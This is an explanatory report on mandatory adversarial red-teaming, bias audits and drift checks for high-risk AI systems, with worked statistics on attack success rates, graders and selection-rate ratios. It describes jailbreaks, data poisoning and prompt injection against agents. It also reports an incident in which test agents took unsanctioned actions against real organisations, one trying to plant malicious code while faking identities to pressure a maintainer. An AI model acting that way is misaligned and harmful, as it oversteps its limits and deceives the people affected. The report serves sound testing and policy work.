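# Mandatory adversarial simulations, bias audits and drift detection before high-tier AI systems are deployed

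## What the three tests check and which AI systems they are meant for

Proposals to require testing of artificial intelligence (AI) systems before deployment often include three tests. In an adversarial simulation, or red-teaming, people or software try to make the system fail or misbehave before real attackers do. A bias audit measures how the system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. A drift check looks for signs that the system will work less well as conditions change after training. The proposals mainly concern high-tier systems, which regulators place in a strict class because of their use or capability.

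Two systems illustrate how the tests differ. One is a tool that ranks job applicants, of a kind described in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It reads CVs and other records of skills, education and past jobs, compares them with a job description or past hiring data, and produces a score, a "top 5" list or a label such as "high fit". Recruiters can overrule it, but its rankings are a primary input to their decision.

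The other is an agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. Suppose a company connects a large language model to its email, files and payment software, and staff ask it to chase invoices or arrange a conference. The agent sends the emails itself, whereas the ranking tool produces a number for a person to read. In the terms used in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the ranking tool is narrow AI, built for one task or a few similar ones, while the model inside the agent is general-purpose AI.

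### What each test is for

An adversarial simulation tests whether someone who is trying hard can make the system do what it should not. Bengio and colleagues define red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In AI, this often means searching for inputs that bring out bad behaviour. Red-teaming differs from ordinary quality testing because it involves an opponent. If a system fails on one request in a million, ordinary users may never notice, but an attacker needs only to find that request and repeat it.

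What counts as a failure depends on the system. Testers check a chatbot for harmful text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that they have to check an agent for harmful actions, because it can reply politely while leaking data through one of its tools. Testers who read only the office agent's replies would miss such a leak, so they also need to check its outgoing mail and payments. For the ranking tool, the most likely adversary is an applicant who wants a better score than their record deserves.

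A bias audit checks whether the system selects people from some groups less often than others, or makes more mistakes about them. It needs no opponent, and it can find bias in software that has no obvious malfunction. The Commission worries that the ranking tool could give low ranks to candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities, or exclude them altogether. If the tool learned from the decisions of managers who preferred men, it might predict very accurately whom those managers would have hired, and so repeat their preference. A rejected woman could not tell from her own case whether this had happened. The pattern shows up only in counts over many applicants, which is why the audit measures groups.

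The bias a tool shows also depends on where it operates. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), separates weaknesses that lie mainly in the model, such as sensitivity to hostile inputs, from harms such as bias that emerge when models, data, users and settings interact. On that view, the same ranking tool could show a wide gap between men and women at a haulage firm and almost none at a hospital, because the two employers have different applicants and choose different cut-offs.

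A drift check looks for changes that could make the other tests' results out of date. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that conventional performance guarantees assume a model will meet the same distribution of data in use as in training. Drift is any change after training that undermines this assumption, whether in the data the model meets, in what the right answers are, or in the model itself. A recession might send the ranking tool many applicants from industries it has rarely seen. This change in the inputs is called data drift. The job might also change so that the experience that used to predict success no longer does, which is called concept drift and can happen even when the CVs look the same as before. The agent can drift because its developer updates the underlying model or because someone redesigns a website it uses.

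This failure is easy to miss because the software keeps running and its output looks normal while its results get worse. But some changes are harmless, such as a shift in the applicant pool that doesn't make the rankings worse, and a check that reacts to any change will then raise false alarms.

### Tiers by use and tiers by capability

A mandate needs a rule for deciding which AI systems must be tested. The rule can be based on a system's purpose or its capabilities. The European Union's AI Act uses both approaches. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

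Under the first approach, the ranking tool is "high-risk" because its intended purpose is recruitment. The Commission treats recruitment this way because it is the main point of entry to the labour market and because employers hold more power and information than applicants. The model's size and sophistication do not affect the classification, so a small model that scores applicants is high-risk, while a much larger one that only converts CVs between file formats may not be. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either, because the system's purpose stays the same.

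A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, has no single purpose to classify. Regulators would like to go by its capability, but that is hard to define in law, so they use the amount of computation that went into training it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule, in which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and looks harder at whoever exceeds it. The report treats useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. In the EU, the threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page in the Act's online edition. The Commission can also designate a model on other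 grounds.

Thresholds based on training compute can miss highly capable systems. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime it reviews counts the compute used in training, and that none attaches a duty to the compute used when the model is running. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it lists four ways for a developer to reach frontier capability while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting a model compute for longer on each answer. It concludes that thresholds are a useful first screen but a poor way to govern what happens after training. This seems right for agents in particular, since the office agent gets much of its power to do damage from its access to email and money, which training compute doesn't measure.

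The tier affects which test matters most. The ranking tool has a fixed purpose, a known population and an output that an auditor can count, so a bias audit produces a meaningful number. The tool's value also depends on a changing labour market, so drift is the other main concern. A frontier model has no applicant pool and no single decision to count. People can ask it for almost anything, and many of the worst outcomes would come from someone deliberately seeking them or from an agent taking a harmful action, so adversarial simulation matters most. The literature divides along similar lines. Bengio and colleagues confine their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier and leave out bias, which the 2025 edition covered.

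The difference is one of emphasis, and some would narrow it. Jiang and colleagues want high-risk systems in general to go through threat modelling (working out who might attack and how), red-teaming and stress tests before deployment. One product can also fall into both tiers. In the European Commission's draft reading, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for everything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion. An office agent sold as able to "handle anything in HR" would probably need both a bias audit and red-teaming.

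### Models, systems and the people answerable for them

A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as an interface, content filters, tools and permissions. The European Commission notes that an AI agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. A test result for the model does not automatically apply to the system. A filter may block something the model would have produced, and a model that looked harmless when it could only write text may be dangerous with access to a bank account.

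Responsibility divides in a similar way. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is a body that develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. For the ranking tool, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer. The agent often involves a third party, because one company trains the model, another (a "downstream provider" in the Act) builds it into a product, and a third uses the product.

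No single party has everything the tests require. The provider knows the model and its training data, but the employer deploying it knows who applied, who was hired and how those people performed. A provider's bias audit may therefore describe a population very different from a given employer's applicants, and checking for drift after release is hard without the employer's records. A company could also take on the legal duties of a provider if it bought an agent for invoices and then repurposed it to shortlist applicants, because it would have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

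Mandates also differ in what happens after a bad result. A release gate bars a system from deployment until it passes a test. The EU's high-risk rules work this way. According to the European Commission, a system must already meet the requirements when its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. For uses such as recruitment, the rules apply from December 2027. A duty to test and disclose is weaker, because the company must publish or report the test result but may release the system whatever the result is. Suppose the ranking tool selects women far less often than men. A release gate that limits this gap would keep the tool off the market until the gap was within the limit. Under a disclosure duty, the company could sell the tool once it had disclosed the gap, and any pressure to fix it would have to come from customers, courts or the press.

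Requiring systems to pass a test before deployment means that someone has to set a pass mark and defend it. It also makes a bad test more harmful, because a false failure keeps a useful system from people and a false pass gives a harmful system official approval.

### Testing for something that has not happened yet

Red teams and bias auditors can test the system as it is now, but a drift check before release is meant to catch changes that haven't happened yet. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that the standard statistical method compares data from before deployment with data from after it. This comparison can't be made before release because there is no post-deployment data yet.

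Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) explain in *Blind-Spot Mass* that detecting a shift requires observations from deployment, but a provider can estimate gaps in the model's existing data beforehand. They adapt a statistical method for estimating the chance of meeting a category absent from a sample. Suppose a provider sorts 1,000 past applications by occupation, education and career pattern, and 40 are each the only one of their kind. The method then estimates a chance of roughly 40 in 1,000, or 4%, that the next application will be of a kind absent from the data. Pal and colleagues extend the method to kinds of case with some examples but too few to rely on.

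The 4% figure is useful, but it holds only if future applicants come from the same population as past ones, and under drift they do not. Before release, a provider can estimate how the model would cope with changes that someone thought to simulate. It can also prepare for drift by recording how the model performs now, deciding what to monitor, and settling who must act when an alarm goes off. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such alarms normally lead to an investigation, a repair to the data pipeline or retraining, all of which happen after release. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to pass a drift test as a condition of release.

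Adversarial simulations and bias audits have the same problem to a lesser degree, because attackers invent new methods and a bias audit's figures become outdated as the applicants change. The AI Act's *Recital 111*, an explanatory note reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

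### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence on how well the tests work comes from several sources, which differ widely in what they can establish. Mathematical proofs can show that no test of a certain kind can provide a given guarantee, whatever the budget, but only in situations that match the proof's assumptions. Controlled experiments are better for finding out whether a particular test works in practice. Researchers plant a known flaw, or change one condition, and see whether the test detects it. The results may not extend to other models or to stronger ones.

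Records of deployed systems show whether drift happens and how much it matters, but they come only from organisations that kept records and were willing to share them. Case reports describe outsiders reviewing a developer's testing, or a test result stopping a release. A single case can show that a test changed a decision, but not how often that happens, because the cases that become public are not a random sample. The closest thing to a trial of a mandate is New York City's law requiring bias audits for some hiring tools. It shows how companies behave when a test is compulsory, but only for one test and one use in one city.

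## How an adversarial simulation is run

The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), published by Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides an adversarial simulation into three stages: planning and preparation, planning and conducting attacks, and reporting with an improvement plan. The planners' choices largely determine what the final figures mean.

### Naming the attackers and what they want

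Testers first write a threat model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts: a rule for what counts as success, the goals attackers might have, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and knowledge.

When an applicant tries to fool the ranking tool, testers might count the attack as successful if a change that adds no skill, qualification or experience moves a CV into the "top 5". For the office agent, the main attacker is an outsider who can send it an email and wants money or files. The attack would succeed if money went to an account the company never approved or a private file reached an outside address.

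Attacks fall into a few broad classes. In one, the attacker slightly alters an input in a way that should not matter but changes the output, as the applicant does. In another, someone corrupts the training data, for instance by adding false records to the hiring history the ranking tool learns from. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied this with Anthropic and found that even a tiny amount of corrupted data can affect the trained model. Testers who see only the finished model may miss such tampering, because the bad behaviour may appear only on particular inputs.

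Users can also ask a model for harmful help that its developer has trained it to refuse. A method that gets past the refusal is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Finally, an attacker can hide hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, which researchers call prompt injection or agent hijacking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to language models' inability to reliably separate trusted instructions from the other text they read. The office agent can't avoid this risk because its job is to read other people's emails. The ranking tool runs the same risk if it uses a language model to read CVs, because applicants write them.

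### Setting the testers' access

The next decision is how much of the system the testers may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the model's written reasoning. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Testers may also get "outside-the-box" material, such as source code, training data and the developer's test results.

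Knowledge of the defences is a separate matter from access to the model. A developer could limit testers to queries and still tell them which filters it uses, or switch the filters off for them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore treat model access, information and time as three separate things. They combine access and information into three levels:

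| Level | Access to the model | Information for testers | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or deployment decisions that depend on the results |

Giving testers inside access, when most real attackers can only query the system, partly makes up for testers having only days to work when attackers may have months. It also lets testers simulate an attacker who has learned how the defences work, such as a former employee of the ranking tool's provider. Jiang and colleagues want high-risk systems tested under both black-box and white-box assumptions.

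With deeper access, testers could leak trade secrets or ways round the safeguards, and the developer has to spend staff time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly contain these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do.

In practice, outside testers get much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that many work through public interfaces or get a short period with a model before launch, rarely starting more than a few weeks ahead. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such limited access is a problem for a release gate, because Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 when deployment depends on the results.

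### Running the attacks

Testers then set a budget of hours, money and attempts, and divide it between software and people. Software can cover a wide range of attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes breaking known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombining them automatically and sending several hundred thousand prompts to four frontier models. People are better at learning from attacks that almost work. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some of those models.

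An experiment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows how much this adaptation can matter. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A red team then developed attacks for that model using some of the agent's tasks, and tried them on tasks it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old and neither rate describes current agents, but a tester using only a fixed list of known attacks would have thought this agent far safer than it was.

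Public competitions do the same on a larger scale. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and found at least one successful attack against every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Testers who develop their attacks on an easy target and reuse them on a harder one will therefore tend to overestimate the harder target's security.

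Agent tests also need an isolated environment, because a successful attack makes the agent carry out the harmful action. To test the office agent, the company would give it a copy of the mailbox, invented suppliers and payment software that moves no money. CAISI used simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking.

An agent can do damage during a test even when nobody is attacking it. UK AISI's incident report on *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* describes a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer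 refused.

The agents did not have to break out of their test environment to reach the internet, because UK AISI had left access open so that they could download tools. Its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic only afterwards. The institute now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor tests live, with the power to block actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported recent incidents. However, testers learn less about a real office from an isolated, artificial one, and the model has more clues that it is in a test.

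### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

Testers usually summarize a simulation by its attack success rate, the share of simulated attacks that achieve their aim. This definition doesn't specify what counts as one attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates generally count goals instead of attempts. Testers often count a goal, such as getting the agent to pay a false invoice, as achieved if any one of their attempts works, so they can raise the rate just by making more attempts.

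Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*) and a tester makes 100 independent attempts (*k*), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Two testers could correctly report 1% and 63% for the same system, one measuring success per attempt and the other per 100 attempts, so a success rate is almost meaningless unless the report also states the number of attempts.

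Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a well-known comparison of two jailbreak methods, whose researchers had reported success rates of 89% and 31% and concluded that the first method was more effective. But those researchers had drawn 392 replies per request for the first method and only one for the second. In their own experiment on Llama 2, an older model, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each harmful request 50 times, with no jailbreak and with the model set to vary its replies widely. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of requests. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although the two studies used different graders.

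The formula fails when attempts are not independent or when *p* varies. If one of 100 goals always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100, whereas the formula gives 63%. Real systems fall between this case and the formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan measured success rates against that model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With a constant, independent 4.7% chance, the formula would give about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are probably lower because some attacks almost never work on the model, however often someone repeats them.

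Attempts can depend on each other in other ways too. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets blocked after three suspicious messages will do worse. If the ranking tool always gives the same CV the same score, sending that CV again doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

Measuring the rate at several budgets is therefore better than calculating it from one. Anthropic's February 2026 technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, as described by VentureBeat, gives rates measured this way. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. No single number would have described that model, and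 even 200 failures in the coding environment do not prove that the true rate there is zero.

Which budget matters most depends on the attacker. An applicant usually gets one submission per vacancy, so the single-attempt rate is a fair guide to that person's chances. The employer has to consider all the applicants together. If 200 applicants each have a 1% chance of cheating the tool, an average of two will succeed, whether or not their attempts are independent. The office agent is more exposed, because an outsider can email it every day for a year at almost no cost. For that attacker, the rate after 100 or more attempts is the realistic one.

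### Time and cost as alternative measures

Testers can instead measure how long an expert takes to succeed for the first time. This is useful when every system eventually breaks, because a pass-or-fail result would then be the same for all of them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records how long experts took to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They took 10 minutes on one model and over 7 hours on another released six months later.

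The time experts take to find a jailbreak is easy to understand but hard to standardise. It depends on who the experts are and whether they know of a published weakness, and one team's first success is a single observation that owes a lot to luck. If the experts find nothing, the time they spent is only a lower bound. A team that finds no jailbreak in 40 hours might have needed one more hour or another year.

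FAR.AI instead estimates how much money an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks. In July 2026, the estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no such jailbreak and put the cost above $14,000. With a standard toolkit, the results don't depend on having a brilliant tester, but the estimates hold only for that toolkit, and FAR.AI calls them optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker.

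A cost estimate of this kind would be useful for the office agent. If an outsider can hijack the agent for $60, and the agent can pay invoices of up to $10,000 without approval, the company would know to lower the limit or improve the defence.

### Grading the results

Testers usually use software to decide whether each attack succeeded, because there are thousands of replies to read. The choice of software can greatly change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small models, using 50 harmful requests. One kind had a success rate of 96.0% under a keyword grader, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no standard refusal phrase. The rate was 2.7% when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing.

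Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 just returned the request in another form, neither refusing nor helping. The graders do not fall into a neat order of strictness with the keyword grader as the most lenient, however. A classifier trained on human preferences, used as a third grader, gave another kind of attack a success rate of zero, while the language model gave it 37.3%. The researchers did not check the graders against independent human labels, so their study is better evidence that graders disagree than that any one of them is right.

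Grader errors can also create a difference between two equally safe systems. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that testers should expect to see is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate, 50%, and the grader grades 80% of each system's replies correctly. For system A, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For system B, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. A regulator would conclude that B was less safe, although the difference comes entirely from the grader's errors.

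More attempts also make false alarms more likely. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such replies. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 Llama 2 replies to each of 50 plain requests. The keyword grader counted a success for every request, and the language-model grader counted one for half of them. An informal reading by hand suggested about 42%.

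The test requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from a published test set. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A model that answers a harmless question has not failed, even if the test counts the answer as a failure.

Both running examples are easier to grade than a chatbot, because testers can look at what happened instead of interpreting prose. For the agent, they check the test ledger and outgoing mail. For the ranking tool, they compare a CV's position before and after the change, although a person still has to confirm that the change added no real qualification.

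Testers also need to record how serious each success was. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Neither average shows that stealing data had a low success rate but would do great damage, or that running a malicious script was likely to succeed and dangerous.

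### Fixing, retesting and reporting

Testers pass their findings to the developer, who tries to fix the weaknesses. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, said of the companies, "They try to fix it, report something back to us." The team then needs to attack again with both old and new methods, because a developer can easily block the exact attacks in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. The Claude model in CAISI's experiment resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor did, but new attacks still succeeded.

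A retest should also cover ordinary work. An office agent that refuses all invoices will never pay a false one, but it also can't do its job. After a repair, the ranking tool might reject every CV with an unusual layout or career history, which could shut out honest applicants and change the results of the bias audit.

For a regulator to compare two systems, the report on each would need to contain at least:

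- the exact version tested, with the tools and safeguards that were active
- the threat model, the rule for success and the set of goals
- the testers' access, information, time and skills
- the number of attempts per goal, the rule for stopping, and success rates at several budgets, including one attempt
- the rate for plain requests with no attack, at the same budgets
- the grading method and its error rates on each system, checked against human judgements
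- results for each type of harm, with the variation between repeated runs
- the repairs made and the results of the retest.

The two reports also have to match on most of these points. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack beat another by 32 percentage points on the same model, then lost to it by 50 points after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. Agent tests vary even more, and Syed and colleagues say studies are hard to compare directly because their tasks, threat models and reporting practices differ.

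A regulator could avoid much of this by having one team test both systems under the same conditions, as FAR.AI did with its four models. A fixed set of attacks may suit one system's weaknesses and miss the other's, so it would be fairer to give the team the same time, access and money for each system and let it tailor its attacks to each one.

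## How a bias audit is calculated

A bias audit is mostly simple counting. The auditor picks a decision to examine, the groups to compare and a set of data, and these choices can change the result. The auditor then works out how often each group gets the good outcome and, where possible, how often the tool is wrong about its members. Finally, the auditor checks whether chance could explain the differences, looks for causes and writes a report.

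### Choosing the decision, the groups and the data

For the ranking tool, the decision could be a place in the "top 5", an interview or a job offer. An auditor can learn most about the tool itself from the "top 5". Job offers are better evidence of what happens to applicants, but they also depend on the recruiters who overruled the tool and the managers who held the interviews.

US auditors usually compare men with women, and compare the race and ethnicity categories on a reporting form from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. The EEOC collected this information from employers for six decades, but voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues), a study of New York City's compulsory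 bias audits, recommends also covering characteristics such as disability, pregnancy and age. Employers may have no record of these, and EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) distinguishes historical data, which come from employers' actual use of a tool, from test data, which are all other data. An unused tool has no historical data, so before release an auditor has to run old or synthetic (invented) applications through it. Old applications come from real people, though perhaps from a different job market. The auditor can invent as many applications as the budget allows, but has to guess what real ones look like.

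The choice of data matters because the size of a gap depends partly on who applies, as with the haulage firm and the hospital. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) measures disparity as the largest difference in average outcome between any two groups. If the ranking tool marks women down only when they have had one rare type of career, that difference will be tiny wherever few applicants have had that career.

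Pooling data from several jobs can also mislead. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for one job, and the tool advances 60% of each group. For another job, 20 men and 80 women apply, and it advances 20% of each group. The tool advances men and women at the same rate within each job, but in the pooled data 52 of 100 men advance, compared with 28 of 100 women.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

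A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978 guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The women's ratio of 0.8 just meets the rule, but it would have been 0.78 if one fewer woman had advanced.

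The rule is a screening device, so a result below 0.8 does not prove unlawful discrimination. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes it as a way to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies. If a procedure has an adverse impact, the employer must provide evidence that it is valid for the job, or justify it in another lawful way.

A ratio of selection rates can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. In one of the EEOC's illustrations, a check on arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is about 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies would still treat the check as having an adverse impact, because it disqualifies Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often. When few people advance, the ratio can make a small difference look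 large. Selection rates of 1.0% and 1.3% give a ratio of 0.77, although the gap is only three applicants in a thousand.

The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they embody an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 on rescinding parts of them, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis in the Daily Report, argues that employers would still be liable for disparate impact. Auditors can still calculate impact ratios even if the federal threshold is dropped, and New York City's rules require the ratio without setting a pass mark.

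### Testing for chance

Even a fair tool will rarely select two groups at exactly the same rate. To see whether chance could explain a gap, an auditor can compare it with the variation that chance alone would produce:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a *z* above 1.96 is statistically significant, because a fair tool would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time.

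In the example, *p* is 90/200, or 0.45, and *z* is about 1.4, so the difference is not statistically significant. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same selection rates, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but *z* is about 14, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference.

A confidence interval gives the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data fit both a severe disadvantage for women and a slight advantage. With 10,000 in each group, it runs from about 0.78 to 0.83. The larger audit shows that women advance less often than men, but not whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

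A non-significant result is weak evidence of fairness when the sample is small. If the tool's long-run selection rates were 50% and 40%, an audit of 100 men and 100 women would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time. The EEOC did not rely mainly on significance tests because, in a small sample, they often fail to confirm even a large real difference.

The four-fifths rule has the opposite weakness, because a single hire can change the result when the numbers are small. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies would not infer adverse impact from these figures alone, although they might if the pattern continued. It makes sense to report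 both measures, since the ratio measures the size of the gap and the significance test measures how easily chance could produce it.

### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't show whether the tool chose the right people. For that, the auditor needs to know who was suited to the job. The false negative rate is the share of suited applicants whom the tool rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuited applicants whom it advances. Suppose that half the men and half the women in the example are suited:

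| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suited, advanced | 40 | 30 |
| Suited, rejected | 10 | 20 |
| Unsuited, advanced | 10 | 10 |
| Unsuited, rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |

The tool meets the four-fifths rule, but it rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. An auditor who compared only false positive rates would find no difference between women and men.

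Equal selection rates can hide even worse errors. If the tool chose 50 men as accurately as in the table and picked 50 women at random, the impact ratio would be 1.0, but the tool would reject half of the suited women and only a fifth of the suited men.

A tool that gives probabilities is calibrated across groups if a score means the same thing in each group. For example, about 80% of the men who score 80% are suited to the job, and so are about 80% of the women who score 80%. But a calibrated tool can still be useless for one group. Suppose a tool gives 50 men a score of 80%, and 40 of them are suited, while it gives another 50 men a score of 20%, and 10 of them are suited. It can't distinguish suited women from unsuited ones, so it gives all 100 women a score of 50%, and 50 of them are suited. Every score is accurate on average, but an employer who interviews only people scoring above 60%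 will interview no women.

A tool generally cannot equalise all these measures at once when the proportion of applicants who are suitable differs between groups, so someone has to decide which errors matter most.

Error rates are also hard to measure in hiring audits because an employer finds out how well people do the job only if it hires them, so it can't count the suitable applicants it turned away. It could get some evidence by giving every applicant a skills test, or by advancing a few at random regardless of what the tool recommends, but both cost money. The standard for who counts as suitable may also be biased if it's based on ratings from managers who prefer men.

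### Scores and cut-offs

Many tools produce a score and leave employers to decide what score is high enough. Under the New York City rule, auditors of these tools calculate each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In the rule's made-up example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.82.

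The median is convenient because an auditor can use it without knowing any employer's cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues call it unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. The ranking tool's "top 5" could lie far above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, but the 20 highest scorers might be 15 men and 5 women. If an employer interviews only those 20, the ratio is 0.33.

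*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found nearly equal hiring rates across race and gender at the lowest threshold and some evidence of disparities at higher thresholds, though the estimates were imprecise. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores. The threshold an employer uses matters most to its applicants, but a provider auditing the system before release may not know it.

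### Overlapping groups, small groups and missing data

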